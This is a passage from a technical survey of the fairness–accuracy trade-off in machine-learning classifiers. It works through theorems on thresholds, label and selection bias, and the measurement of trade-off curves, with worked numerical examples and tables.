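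The formulas do not specify how to treat an applicant who is exactly at the threshold. Menon and Williamson expect few such applicants, but the outcome depends on them in the example with perfect information. Everyone's probability in that example is 0 or 1, so raising λ changes no decisions until λ reaches 1. The threshold is then 1 for group A and 0 for group B, so all of group A's repayers and all of group B's defaulters are exactly at their group's threshold. The lender has to decide, by lot or otherwise, how many of them to treat wrongly.

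### How much fairness is free

Menon and Williamson call the fairness of the most accurate classifier τ*, and any fairness requirement up to that level can be met without losing accuracy. If several classifiers tie for the highest accuracy, τ* is the fairness of the fairest one. In the example above with perfect information, any limit of 0.2 or more on the parity gap leaves accuracy unchanged. In the population with uncertain repayment, even a limit of zero doesn't reduce accuracy.

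Menon and Williamson derived a formula for τ* that depends on two properties of the data. When the features that predict repayment also predict membership of group A, less fairness is possible without losing accuracy than when the features predict membership poorly. If the features carry no information about membership, every classifier that uses only those features satisfies parity.

In one of their examples, each person has a single feature that is spread evenly between −1 and 1. People above 0 have a positive label, and people above t belong to group A. When t is 0, group and label coincide, so the perfect classifier approves all of group A and nobody in group B, a gap of 100 points. When t is 0.5, it also approves a third of group B, and the gap falls to 67 points. The free region grows as group and label overlap less.

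### Rules that refuse the highest scorers

All the rules so far approve people above a threshold. Wilms and Heitz proved in 2026 that the best rule sometimes approves people below a threshold and refuses those above it in one of the groups.

Their theorem covers any decision-maker who would approve exactly the people with a positive label if the labels were known. Fairness can be any single score calculated from the average benefit each group receives. The benefit may depend on the decision and the true label, but two members of a group with the same decision and label must benefit equally. The theorem also assumes that each person's probability of a positive label is known, that these probabilities are spread over a continuous range, and that the rule can treat the groups separately. Under these conditions, every rule on the frontier sets one threshold for each group and approves either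 only the people above it or only the people below it.

Upper thresholds never appear on the frontier for demographic parity, which counts every approval as the same benefit. They can appear when a positive decision harms some people. Wilms and Heitz consider a treatment worth +1 to a patient who has the disease and −1 to one who does not, because of severe side effects. A patient who has the disease with probability p gains 2p − 1 on average from treatment. The provider gains 1 for treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 for treating a healthy one, so its average gain from treating this patient is 1.5p − 0.5. Without a fairness requirement, it therefore treats everyone with p above one third.

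Now suppose that the groups must benefit equally and that group 1 benefits more. The provider can lower group 1's average benefit by treating more of its healthy members, so the threshold there falls from one third towards 0. If group 1 still benefits more once everyone in it is treated, the provider has to start withholding treatment. If it refuses a patient who is certainly sick, it loses 1 and the group's total benefit falls by 1. If it refuses a patient with a 60% chance of being sick, it loses only 0.4, but the total benefit falls by just 0.2, so it loses twice as much per unit of benefit removed. The provider therefore loses least by refusing the patients who need the treatment most.

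In Wilms and Heitz's artificial population, this happened once the permitted difference in benefit fell below 0.18. When no difference was permitted, the rule with an upper threshold gave the provider much higher utility than the best rule with ordinary thresholds. A study that tries only ordinary thresholds would therefore overstate how much utility the provider must give up for this kind of fairness. But few people would call the rule with an upper threshold fair, and a hospital would find it hard to defend to its patients.

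Upper thresholds can also be optimal when approved people must turn out positive equally often in every group. The theorem does not cover equalized odds, which combines two scores.

### Which inputs create a conflict

The fairness measures so far compare approvals or benefits. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024) compare groups' error rates instead. They count a classifier as fairer if the difference between these rates is smaller, and as more accurate if both rates are lower. They ask which inputs force a choice between fairness and accuracy.

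The answer depends on which group has the lower error rate when a designer minimises one group's error and ignores the other's. Inputs are "group-balanced" if each group has the lower error rate under the algorithm that is best for it, and "group-skewed" if the same group has the lower error rate under both algorithms. Inputs can be skewed when a hospital has more accurate records for rich patients than for poor ones. They can be balanced when the same input means opposite things for the two groups. For example, frequent changes of address might signal a new job for people with high incomes and an eviction for people with low incomes.

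Liang and colleagues proved that with balanced inputs, no point on the frontier has higher error rates for both groups than another point on it. Making the error rates more equal therefore lowers one group's rate and raises the other's. With skewed inputs, there is usually a part of the frontier where the only way to bring the two error rates closer is to raise both. The theorem assumes two groups, a finite set of possible inputs, known probabilities and decisions that can be randomised, but it holds for any way of scoring errors.

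Even on balanced data, equalising the error rates between groups can raise the overall error rate, if one group's error rate rises more than the other's falls.

One of their examples has a single yes-or-no score that is right for 75% of the Red group and 67% of the Blue group. Half of each group has a positive label. Following the score is the best algorithm for both groups and leaves Red with the lower error rate, so the input is skewed. If the two groups are equally large, the error rates are:

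| Algorithm | Red | Blue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the score | 25.0% | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| Best with equal error rates, group known | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Best with equal error rates, group unknown | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

If the algorithm is given each person's group, it can ignore the score for some Red people until Red's error rate rises to match Blue's. Without that information, any use of the score lowers Red's error rate more than Blue's, so the rates are equal only when the algorithm ignores the score altogether. Equalizing error rates therefore reduces accuracy by 4 points when the algorithm has group membership and by 21 points when it does not.

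Neither way of equalising the error rates helps Blue. Liang and colleagues proved that this holds generally when the inputs reveal the group. In that case, the group with the higher error rate already has the lowest rate it can get, and further equality comes entirely from worse decisions for the other group. Better information about Blue would help more than any constraint on the algorithm.

They also examined two healthcare datasets. One had skewed inputs. In the other, both groups had the same error rate under the algorithm that was best for each, so equal error rates did not require any loss of accuracy.

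### When equal opportunity leaves nothing better than a constant

Hardt and colleagues favoured equal opportunity partly because a perfect classifier satisfies it, but a perfect classifier is possible only when the features determine the label. Pinzón and colleagues proved that when people with identical features can have different labels, equal opportunity can rule out every classifier that is more accurate than predicting the same label for everyone. This holds even for randomised classifiers and classifiers that use group membership. Populations where this happens exist for any set of features with at least two possible values, but the proof does not show that they are common.

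Their smallest example has one yes-or-no feature and two groups:

| Group | Feature | Share of the population | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 45% |
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 80% |

The most accurate classifier approves everyone except the people in the top row, and it is right 68.75% of the time. It approves all the actual positives in group 1 but only 36% of those in group 0. Approving the top row as well equalises these rates with the smallest loss of accuracy, since those people are nearly as likely to be positive as negative. The classifier then approves everybody, and its accuracy falls to 65%, the overall base rate.

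The classifier no longer uses the features at all, so it loses all the accuracy they added. That loss is only 3.75 percentage points, because the features were barely useful to begin with.

Pinzón and colleagues also found that a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and still be more accurate than a constant one if each group contains some people with a probability above one half and some with a probability below it. The example doesn't meet this condition, because nobody in group 1 has a probability below one half.

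Detailed data usually meet this condition. To produce the problem on Adult, Pinzón and colleagues had to keep only six columns, reduce each to two values and randomly lower the rate of positive labels by 30% for both sexes. The best classifier that satisfied equal opportunity then gave everybody a negative prediction. They describe the changes as "not so arbitrary", since analysts do simplify data in this way, but the problem appeared in the altered dataset, not the original.

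### Which limits are unavoidable

The broadest claim about unavoidable costs comes from Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, who concludes from one theorem that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair". The theorem concerns one group, which makes up a share p of the population. Let e be the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve for this group, and let r be everyone else's error rate divided by the group's, so that r = 1 means equality. If e is above zero, every rule satisfies

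overall error ≥ r·e when r ≤ 1, and overall error ≥ r·(1 − p)·e when r > 1.

The proof assumes that the inputs reveal who belongs to the group. It allows any non-negative measure of error and any kind of rule.

At r = 1, the overall error cannot be lower than e. In the Red and Blue example, e is one third for Blue, and an algorithm that knows the group achieves exactly that error. But if both groups are equally hard to predict, the most accurate rule already has equal error rates and meets the bound. The theorem implies a trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates only when one group is harder to predict than the other, so it does not support the claim that every rule is bad or unfair.

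Than presents the framework as also covering demographic parity and equalized odds, by counting approvals, or one type of mistake, as the "error". But the theorem doesn't apply to these measures, because it requires the lowest possible "error" to be above zero. Refusing everyone brings the approval rate to zero, and a classifier that gives everyone the same decision can bring either type of mistake to zero.

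Another of Than's theorems concerns learning from n records when a perfect rule exists. For every learning method, some population makes the expected value of r at least 1/4. The theorem puts a floor c under the group's error rate to avoid dividing by zero. A method with r = 1 satisfies the bound, so the theorem does not rule out equality. The population constructed in the proof is more informative. Everyone in the group has the same label, and everyone else is divided into at least 2n types with random labels. At least half of these types don't appear in the records, so the method has to guess their labels and, on average, gets at least a quarter of the people outside the group wrong. Most methods would do much better inside the group, but only because there is no pattern to learn outside it.

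Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. The argument uses a lower bound of c·(1 − p)/4 on the worst-case overall error, where a larger c means stricter fairness. But the worst-case error does not depend on c, and the bound holds for every c up to 1. Setting c to 1 therefore gives a minimum error of (1 − p)/4 for any amount of data, with or without a fairness requirement. The result shows that no method can learn every possible pattern, but it does not show that fairness requires more data.

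The last theorem applies the same bound as the first to a restricted family of models, with e now the lowest error rate that any model in the family can achieve for the group. For example, a straight-line model may fit most people well but miss a curved pattern in a small group. Requiring equal error rates would then lower accuracy within that family, even if a more flexible model could predict everyone perfectly. Engineers can remove this loss by changing the model, but if the inputs make one group harder to predict, that difference remains until someone collects better inputs.

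## Can fairness raise accuracy when the labels are biased?

In practice, accuracy is the share of a classifier's predictions that match the recorded labels. Those labels often stand in for something nobody recorded. A court that wants to know who will commit another crime has data on whom the police arrested, and an employer that wants to know who would do a job well has data on whom past managers hired. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that such substitutions are unavoidable because nobody can measure qualities like employability directly.

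Label bias means that errors in the recorded labels depend on group membership. A widely used US healthcare algorithm had this problem because it treated patients' health costs as a measure of their needs. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) recount in *How to be fair?* that the health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Black patients were therefore sicker, on average, than white patients with the same risk score. Even perfect predictions of costs would have been inaccurate measures of need.

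A developer who picks a classifier using biased labels may miss the one that is most accurate on the true labels. A fairness requirement can bring the choice closer to that classifier.

### An employer with biased records

A hypothetical employer has records of 100 past applicants from each of two groups. In each group, 40 of the 50 people who passed a test were qualified, as were 10 of the 50 who failed. The records for group A are correct, but managers recorded half of group B's qualified people as unqualified, both among those who passed and among those who failed.

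| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified, in either group | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Recorded as qualified, group A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Recorded as qualified, group B | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

Under the rule that best fits the records, the employer hires the people in group A who passed and nobody in group B, because most people in group B have a negative label even if they passed. If the employer requires equal opportunity on the recorded labels, the best rule is to hire everyone who passed, in both groups. Demographic parity leads to the same rule.

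| Requirement | Accuracy by recorded labels | Accuracy by true labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 65% |
| Equal opportunity or demographic parity | 72.5% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | 67.5% | 75% |

An employer with only the records would measure a 5-percentage-point drop in accuracy, even though the fairness requirement raised accuracy by 15 points. The product law has the same problem, because any K calculated for this employer depends on which labels define accuracy.

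Equalized odds does less well because it relies more heavily on the wrong labels. The 20 qualified people in group B who passed but have a negative label count as false positives if the employer hires them. Hiring everyone who passed seems to give group B a false positive rate of 40%, against 20% in group A. To make the rates equal, the employer has to make extra mistakes in group A.

Ignoring group membership would also solve the problem here, without a fairness constraint. Overall, 60 of the 100 people who passed have a positive label, so the most accurate rule that ignores membership again hires everyone who passed. A lending simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) had a similar result. Of the methods it compared, only leaving out group membership and equalising approval rates after training corrected biased repayment labels. Leaving out membership worked because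 the remaining feature was unbiased. When that feature carried historical bias, leaving out membership did not equalise approval rates.

### How much label bias a constraint can correct

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) works out when equal opportunity leads to the best classifier. In its model, group B makes up a share r of the population and has biased records. Truly positive and truly negative members of B stay in the data with probabilities β₊ and β₋, and each positive member who stays then gets a negative label with probability ν. The best classifier approves the same share of both groups and misclassifies a share η of each at random, so the two groups have equal base rates.

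Blum and Stangl proved that, with unlimited data, the classifier that best fits the biased records under equal opportunity is also the best by the true labels if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r·[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r·[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

The first condition ensures that the best rule fits the records better than approving nobody, and the second ensures that it fits them better than approving everybody. Both hold for any amount of bias if group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, or if group B is at most a third and η is below 1/4. A small group B helps because equal opportunity ties its decisions to those for group A. Refusing everyone in group B would mean refusing everyone in group A too, which would fit group A's reliable records very poorly.

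The employer's two groups are equally large, so the outcome depends on how many of group B's qualified people have the wrong label. With η at 0.2 and nobody missing from the records, the conditions give three ranges:

| Qualified people in group B recorded as unqualified | True accuracy with no requirement | True accuracy with equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 37.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Between 37.5% and 75% | 65% | 80% |
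| More than 75% | 65% | 50% |

In the last range, among rules that satisfy equal opportunity, the one that best fits the records hires nobody. Requiring equal opportunity then lowers true accuracy, even though the most accurate rule would satisfy it.

Changing labels does not change whom a classifier approves, so if the best classifier approves both groups at the same rate, it still satisfies demographic parity on the biased records. The employer example fits Blum and Stangl's model and is a counterexample to their claim that demographic parity fails under this kind of label bias. They are right about equalized odds, which rules out the best classifier as soon as any of group B's positive labels are wrong.

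The employer could also have learned the right rule from group A's records alone, because the test means the same thing in both groups. The theorem is more useful when the best rule differs between groups. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the theorem to arbitrary populations and families of models. The extension still requires that the most accurate classifier in the family be fair and that its accuracy advantage over the others be robust.

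### Experiments with two sets of labels

Testing this idea requires both the biased labels and the correct ones. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan obtained both by simulation. In one experiment they generated all the data, with true labels that did not depend on group membership. In another they treated the reoffending labels in COMPAS as correct and added artificial bias. They trained classifiers on the biased labels and scored them against both the biased and the correct labels using the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate.

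The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than an ordinary one when tested against the biased labels, but they scored better against the correct labels, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias. For the COMPAS result, however, Wick and colleagues had selected the test records so that both groups had the same base rate. Without this adjustment, demographic parity lowered the score when the added label bias was small and raised it only when the added bias was large.

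Wick and colleagues acknowledged that their argument can seem circular, since they assume that the truth is fair and then find that fairness helps. They answered that the assumption does not guarantee the result, because a classifier that decides at random is also fair. According to the meta-review from NeurIPS (2019), the reviewers valued the ideas but remained "dissatisfied with the execution".

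Few real datasets have two sets of labels. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used a dataset of 856 pupils whose school performance had been predicted by other people. They trained classifiers on these human predictions and scored them against both the predictions and the pupils' actual results. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the human predictions but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the human predictions did worse on the actual results.

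This is better evidence than a simulation because nobody designed the bias to fit a theory. It is still one small dataset, and Defrance and colleagues note that the actual results probably contain some bias too.

### When people are missing from the records

Selection bias leaves some people out of the data instead of giving them wrong labels. Suppose half of each group is qualified and the features identify those people perfectly, but half of group B's qualified people never entered the records. In the data, a perfectly accurate rule then approves half of group A and only a third of group B. Requiring demographic parity on these data excludes that rule. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both allow it, since it approves every qualified person in the records and no one else.

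Wick and colleagues found the same problem in their artificial data. They kept label bias at 20% and removed more and more positive examples of the protected group from the training data. The ordinary classifier became increasingly unfair to that group. Two methods that enforced parity on the training data overcorrected, became unfair to the other group, and lost accuracy. A third method kept the ratio of approval rates close to 1 because it measured parity on a separate, unlabelled sample without selection bias.

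Favier and colleagues explained mathematically why label bias and selection bias have different effects. Label bias leaves each group's features unchanged, so a classifier has the same parity gap in the biased data as in the whole population. Selection bias changes which people are in the data, so a classifier that would be fair in the population can have a large parity gap in the biased data.

Another remedy is to give group B's positive examples more weight in training until its share of positive labels matches group A's. In Blum and Stangl's model, this corrects either missing positive examples or wrong labels, but it can fail when the two kinds of bias occur together. For example, suppose a quarter of each group is qualified. If half of group B's qualified people have the wrong label and two thirds of its unqualified people are missing, a quarter of its remaining records are labeled positive,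 the same share as in group A. Reweighting then changes nothing and leaves the wrong labels uncorrected.

### When the features are less informative for one group

Labels can be correct while the features describe one group less well than another. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) study this case for equal opportunity. They assume that the recorded labels are true and, for simplicity, that positive and negative labels are equally common in each group.

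They start by measuring how well the features separate the two labels within a group. Let P₁(x) be the distribution of features among the group's qualified people and P₀(x) the distribution among its unqualified people. The measure, called Chernoff information, is

C = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) · P₁(x)^u,

where the sum runs over all features x and the minimum is over u between 0 and 1. If the two distributions are identical, C is 0. It grows as they overlap less, and the best classifier's error rate for the group is at most e^(−C). For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres a distance d apart, C is d²/8.

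In the paper's example, the feature is an exam score. In the privileged group, unqualified people score 0 on average and qualified people score 4, so C is 2. In the unprivileged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so C is 9/8. The most accurate rule accepts scores above 2 in the privileged group and above 2.5 in the unprivileged group. It rejects 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group and 6.7% in the unprivileged group. Lowering the unprivileged group's cut-off to 2 equalises these rates, but the rule then accepts 15.9% of the group's unqualified people, and the group's overall error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

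Dutta and colleagues proved that such a conflict arises exactly when C differs between the groups. Their proof uses bounds on the error rates rather than the rates themselves, so it describes the trade-off approximately.

They also proved that, for the unprivileged group, there are always "ideal distributions" under which the fair rule is the most accurate. To construct them, they multiply powers of the two existing distributions, P₀^(1−w) · P₁^w, and rescale the result to a total of 1. In the exam example, w = −1/3 moves the unqualified people's average from 1 to 0. Both groups then have the same distributions, and a cut-off of 2 is fair and optimal.

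This theorem proves that a population without a trade-off can be described mathematically, but not that the real population would look like that without past injustice. In the example, the correction lowers the scores of unqualified people and leaves those of qualified people unchanged, which fits poorly with the idea that talented people were overlooked. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal distributions are not unique and suggest choosing the ones closest to the existing data.

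Their third result is that collecting a new feature increases C for a group exactly when the feature carries information about the label that the existing features lack. Suppose the unprivileged group takes a second, independent test, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. C rises from 9/8 to 5/4, and the group's accuracy loss from equal opportunity falls from 2.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Removing the conflict entirely would require averages about 2.65 apart on the second test, which would raise C to 2, the privileged group's level.

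Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to this remedy because the extra data collection burdens groups that already face more surveillance. Dutta and colleagues answer that job applicants and patients often want the chance to provide more information, and that an institution can collect the new features for everyone.

### Does the choice of target create the trade-off?

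Cooper and Abrams question whether researchers should describe fairness and accuracy as a trade-off at all. Banks in the United States denied loans to qualified Black applicants for decades, and data from such decisions can label people who would have repaid as likely defaulters. They argue that if accuracy means agreement with those labels, the trade-off sets fairness against past unfairness, which makes it "tautological". They also point out that people speak of the "cost of fairness" but rarely of the "cost of accuracy", so fairness is always the goal that has to be justified.

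Cofone makes a similar argument about reoffending. A model trained on arrests can predict arrests accurately and still overestimate crime by Black defendants, if police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct. Cofone cites one estimate that Black suspects are on average more than twice as likely to be arrested as white suspects, and others that put the gap at 9% to 22%. More arrest data would not correct the error. Cofone concludes that "there can be no general tradeoff between fairness and accuracy".

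This is a strong objection to treating a measured loss of accuracy as a loss to society. When accuracy measured against arrest labels drops 5 points, the number of wrong predictions about crime could rise, fall or stay about the same.

But even with the right target, the most accurate rule may still be unfair by a given measure. Cofone also argues that equalized odds cannot conflict with accuracy because it is defined by error rates. This is mistaken, because a classifier can equalise error rates by making more errors in the group it predicts better. That happens in the exam example when the privileged group's cut-off moves instead.

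### What the records cannot settle

The critics show that labels may be wrong, but correcting them requires knowing how they are wrong. Favier and colleagues proved that when a particular kind of bias could have produced a dataset, many different amounts of that bias fit the data equally well, so the data alone cannot identify the right correction.

One of their invented datasets illustrates the difficulty. It lists 63 men and 37 women by degree:

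| Degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

At every degree level, women are labeled qualified at two thirds the rate of men. The labels may be correct, or men and women with the same degree may be equally likely to be qualified, with a third of the qualified women mislabeled as unqualified. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence from outside the dataset, such as how well people performed after being hired.

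The data can sometimes rule out the possibility that mislabelling fully explains a gap in base rates. If mislabelling here depends only on sex and the true label, men and women cannot have equal true base rates. All the men with doctorates have positive labels and none of the men with bachelor's degrees do, so there is no sign of mislabelling among men, and their base rate is 71%. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have positive labels, so at most a third of the qualified women can have lost theirs. The women's true base rate is therefore at most 15 in 37, or 41%.

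If a third of the qualified women were in fact mislabeled as unqualified, the rule that is most accurate on the corrected labels approves everyone with a master's degree or a doctorate. This includes every qualified man and woman, so the rule satisfies equal opportunity with no loss of accuracy. But it approves 84% of the men and 46% of the women. The most accurate way to reach demographic parity is to refuse about 24 of the men with master's degrees, 18 of whom are qualified, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 78%.

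## How is the trade-off curve measured on a real dataset?

Engineers who don't know the true probabilities trace a curve by training and testing classifiers. They choose an accuracy measure and a fairness measure, set some records aside for testing, and train a series of models that give increasing weight to fairness. Then they plot each model's accuracy on the test records against its fairness gap. Each of these steps can distort the curve.

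### Training the models

Most methods give weight to fairness by adding a penalty. The computer adjusts the model to minimise

prediction loss + λ · (fairness penalty),

where a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. In the experiments of Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, a typical method needed about 40 models for one curve. At roughly 100 minutes per model, that is 67 hours of computing.

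The penalty is only a proxy for the gap in approval rates. Approval rates jump when an applicant crosses the threshold, but the usual training methods need quantities that change smoothly, so many penalties compare the groups' average predicted probabilities instead. Suppose everyone in group A has a predicted probability of 0.6, while half of group B has 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so the penalty is zero, but a threshold of 0.5 approves all of group A and only half of group B.

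Poor training has a similar effect. When Taufiq and colleagues stopped training a model on COMPAS after 20 passes through the data instead of allowing up to 1,000, its fairness gaps were clearly larger at the same accuracy. Someone who saw only that curve would underestimate how fair a model trained on COMPAS can be at a given accuracy.

Testing too few values of λ can hide the curve's shape, because equal steps in λ do not give equal steps in fairness. When models are trained to recognise smiles in CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, the parity gap rises sharply once accuracy passes 90%. A grid with only one or two models above 90% accuracy would not show the bend.

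### Noise in the gap

Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 applicants, 950 from group A and 50 from group B. The model approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B, so the measured parity gap is 10 points. Another 1,000 applicants would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation:

SE = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

= √( 0.5 × 0.5/950 + 0.4 × 0.6/50 )

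= √( 0.00026 + 0.00480 ) ≈ 0.071.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, from −4 to 24 points. The true gap could therefore be zero or more than twice the measured gap. The accuracy estimate is much less noisy. If accuracy is 80% on the same applicants, its standard error is 1.3 points.

Nearly all the noise in the gap comes from the 50 applicants in group B, so testing more people from group A barely helps:

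| Test applicants | Standard error of the parity gap |
|---|---|
| 950 from A, 50 from B | 7.1 points |
| 10,950 from A, 50 from B | 6.9 points |
| 500 from A, 500 from B | 3.1 points |

The equal opportunity gap is even noisier, because it depends only on applicants who would repay. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, the first test set contains 15 repayers from group B. With true positive rates near 80% in both groups, the standard error of the gap is 10.5 percentage points.

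Researchers usually plot the absolute value of the gap, which biases it upward near zero. If the true gap is zero and the standard error is 7 points, the plotted gap will average between 5 and 6 points. The curve can then appear to stop short of parity even though the model has reached it.

To show the effect of noise on real data, Taufiq and colleagues split 2,000 COMPAS records at random into two parts and tested the same model on each. For accuracies between 62% and 66%, one part gave visibly larger gaps than the other. A reader who thought the two curves came from different methods would have judged one method worse.

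Choosing models by their test results turns this noise into a bias. Suppose an engineer trains 40 equally accurate models that all have a true gap of 10 points, tests them on 500 applicants from each group, and reports the model with the smallest measured gap. If the errors in the measured gaps were independent, the reported gap would average about 3 points. These errors tend to go in the same direction when models are tested on the same applicants, so the bias is smaller but still present. Engineers can avoid it by choosing models on one set of records and reporting their results on another.

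### One model for the whole curve

To reduce the computing, Taufiq and colleagues adapted a technique called You Only Train Once (YOTO), which trains a single model for all values of λ. The model receives λ as an extra input. For each batch of training records, the computer draws a new λ between 0.000001 and 10 and adjusts the model to do well at that value. Small additional networks convert λ into a scale s and a shift m, which change the model's internal values:

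new value = s(λ) · old value + m(λ).

After training, an engineer can enter any λ and get the corresponding classifier. The whole curve takes one training run of about 105 minutes.

Taufiq and colleagues then calculate confidence limits for the smallest gap that any model in a given family, such as neural networks, can reach at each accuracy. They use a calibration set, which is a part of the data that played no role in training. The upper limit takes three steps:

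1. Choose a λ and measure the model's accuracy and gap on the calibration set.
2. Calculate a value L that the true accuracy exceeds with 97.5% confidence, and a value U that the true gap stays below with 97.5% confidence. Both statements then hold together with at least 95% confidence.
3. Conclude that the smallest possible gap at accuracy L is at most U, because this model already achieves it.

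The argument works even for a badly trained model, although U is then higher than necessary.

A lower limit is harder to justify because a better model could have a smaller gap at the same accuracy. The lower limit therefore has to subtract an unknown amount Δ, the difference between the model's gap and the smallest possible gap at that accuracy. Taufiq and colleagues estimate Δ by training two ordinary models at random values of λ. If either one beats the YOTO model, they lower the limit by the largest advantage they observe. They also prove that Δ shrinks towards zero as the training data grow, but the proof only covers a model with the smallest possible gap on the training data at a required accuracy, which training with a smooth penalty is not guaranteed to find.

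The paper compares four ways of calculating the margins. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, gives accuracy a margin of √(log(2/α)/(2n)) for n calibration records and a confidence level of 1 − α. At 95% confidence, with a tenth of each dataset used for calibration, the margin is 5.5 percentage points on COMPAS, 1.9 on Adult and 1.0 on CelebA.

One way to estimate the gap is to match each member of the smaller group with a random member of the larger group and average the differences. This simplifies the statistics but leaves out the rest of the larger group. For the lender with 50 applicants from group B, matching would raise the standard error from 7.1 to 9.9 points.

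The 95% confidence applies to each point separately, so the limits will often miss the true value somewhere along a full curve. To keep 95% confidence across 40 points chosen in advance, an engineer can divide α by 40, which makes Hoeffding's margins 41% wider.

### Results for published methods

Taufiq and colleagues used the upper limits to check seven ways of training fair classifiers on four datasets and three fairness measures. If a point lies above the upper limit, some model in the family probably has a smaller gap at the same accuracy. In a second check, they also allowed for noise in each method's own test results.

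| Method | Points above the limit | After allowing for the method's own noise |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 20% |
| Randomised thresholds | 35% | 23% |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | 33% | 25% |
| Reductions | 21% | 18% |
| Linear penalty | 14% | 11% |
| Kernel-density penalty | 3% | 0% |
| Separate models with YOTO's penalty | 2% | 2% |

In adversarial training, a second model predicts each person's group from the classifier's outputs, and the classifier learns to make that prediction difficult. Randomised thresholds adjust a model after training. Reductions replace the fairness requirement with a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes count for more. The other methods differ mainly in the smooth penalty they use.

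Taufiq and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar, but more than half of the verdicts against adversarial training disappear in the second check. Five of the seven methods still had between a tenth and a quarter of their points above the limit, so a formula fitted to one of these curves would partly describe the method's failures.

The YOTO model is limited on Adult and COMPAS, where it is a logistic regression in which λ only scales and shifts the final score. As long as the scale is positive, every classifier on the curve ranks applicants in the same order and differs only in its cut-off. Separately trained regressions can weigh the features differently at each λ. On Adult, a quarter of these regressions' points for demographic parity and about half for equalized odds were better than the lower limit until Taufiq and colleagues corrected the limit for Δ.

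### Moving along the curve after training

A company may need to change the balance between fairness and accuracy after deploying a model, for instance because a regulator tightens the rules. YOTO allows this, and so does FairBayes, a simpler method that estimates each applicant's probability and then adjusts a separate threshold for each group. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) try to improve the model before adjusting the thresholds.

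Sakata and Fukuchi start from the thresholds that give exact parity. Relaxing the requirement moves the thresholds back towards one half and reverses some decisions. Accuracy rises fastest when the people whose decisions are reversed have probabilities far from one half, close to the exact-parity threshold. They therefore train the model's internal features to move probabilities towards that threshold, while a second term in the training objective keeps the predictions accurate. A quick search then finds the thresholds for any permitted gap without retraining.

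Separate thresholds already reach the frontier when the probabilities are exact, so this can help only by correcting an imperfect model.

Sakata and Fukuchi compared methods by hypervolume, the area between a method's curve and the worst corner of the plot, where accuracy is low and the parity gap is large. A larger area means a better trade-off.

| Dataset | YOTO | FairBayes | Sakata and Fukuchi's method | Best method that needs retraining |
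|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.607 | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| UTKFace | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.649 | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

UTKFace is another set of face photographs. The new method beat FairBayes on all four datasets, but on Adult the difference of 0.016 was smaller than the standard deviation across five runs, which was about 0.04.

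YOTO ranked last by hypervolume on every dataset. Hypervolume also increases with the range a method covers, and on a second measure, which counts poor points against a method, YOTO was last only on COMPAS. Still, the result is a reason to treat a YOTO curve as one method's curve rather than the frontier. Taufiq and colleagues' upper limits remain valid if the model is poor, but their lower limits depend on two extra models being good enough to show that it is poor.

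### Estimating the frontier from probabilities

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the trade-off curve without training a fair classifier. The method requires only each person's group and a soft label c, which is the probability that the person's label is positive. Without a fairness requirement, the lowest possible error rate is the average of min(c, 1 − c).

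With a parity requirement, the best rule has a threshold for each group. If group A has the higher approval rate and the groups' shares of the population are π_A and π_B, the thresholds are

1/2 + λ/(2π_A) for group A and 1/2 − λ/(2π_B) for group B.

The smaller group's threshold moves further. If group B is 5% of the population and λ is 0.02, the threshold is 0.30 for group B and 0.51 for the larger group. A few extra approvals change a small group's approval rate a lot, so a greater loss of accuracy on each one is acceptable.

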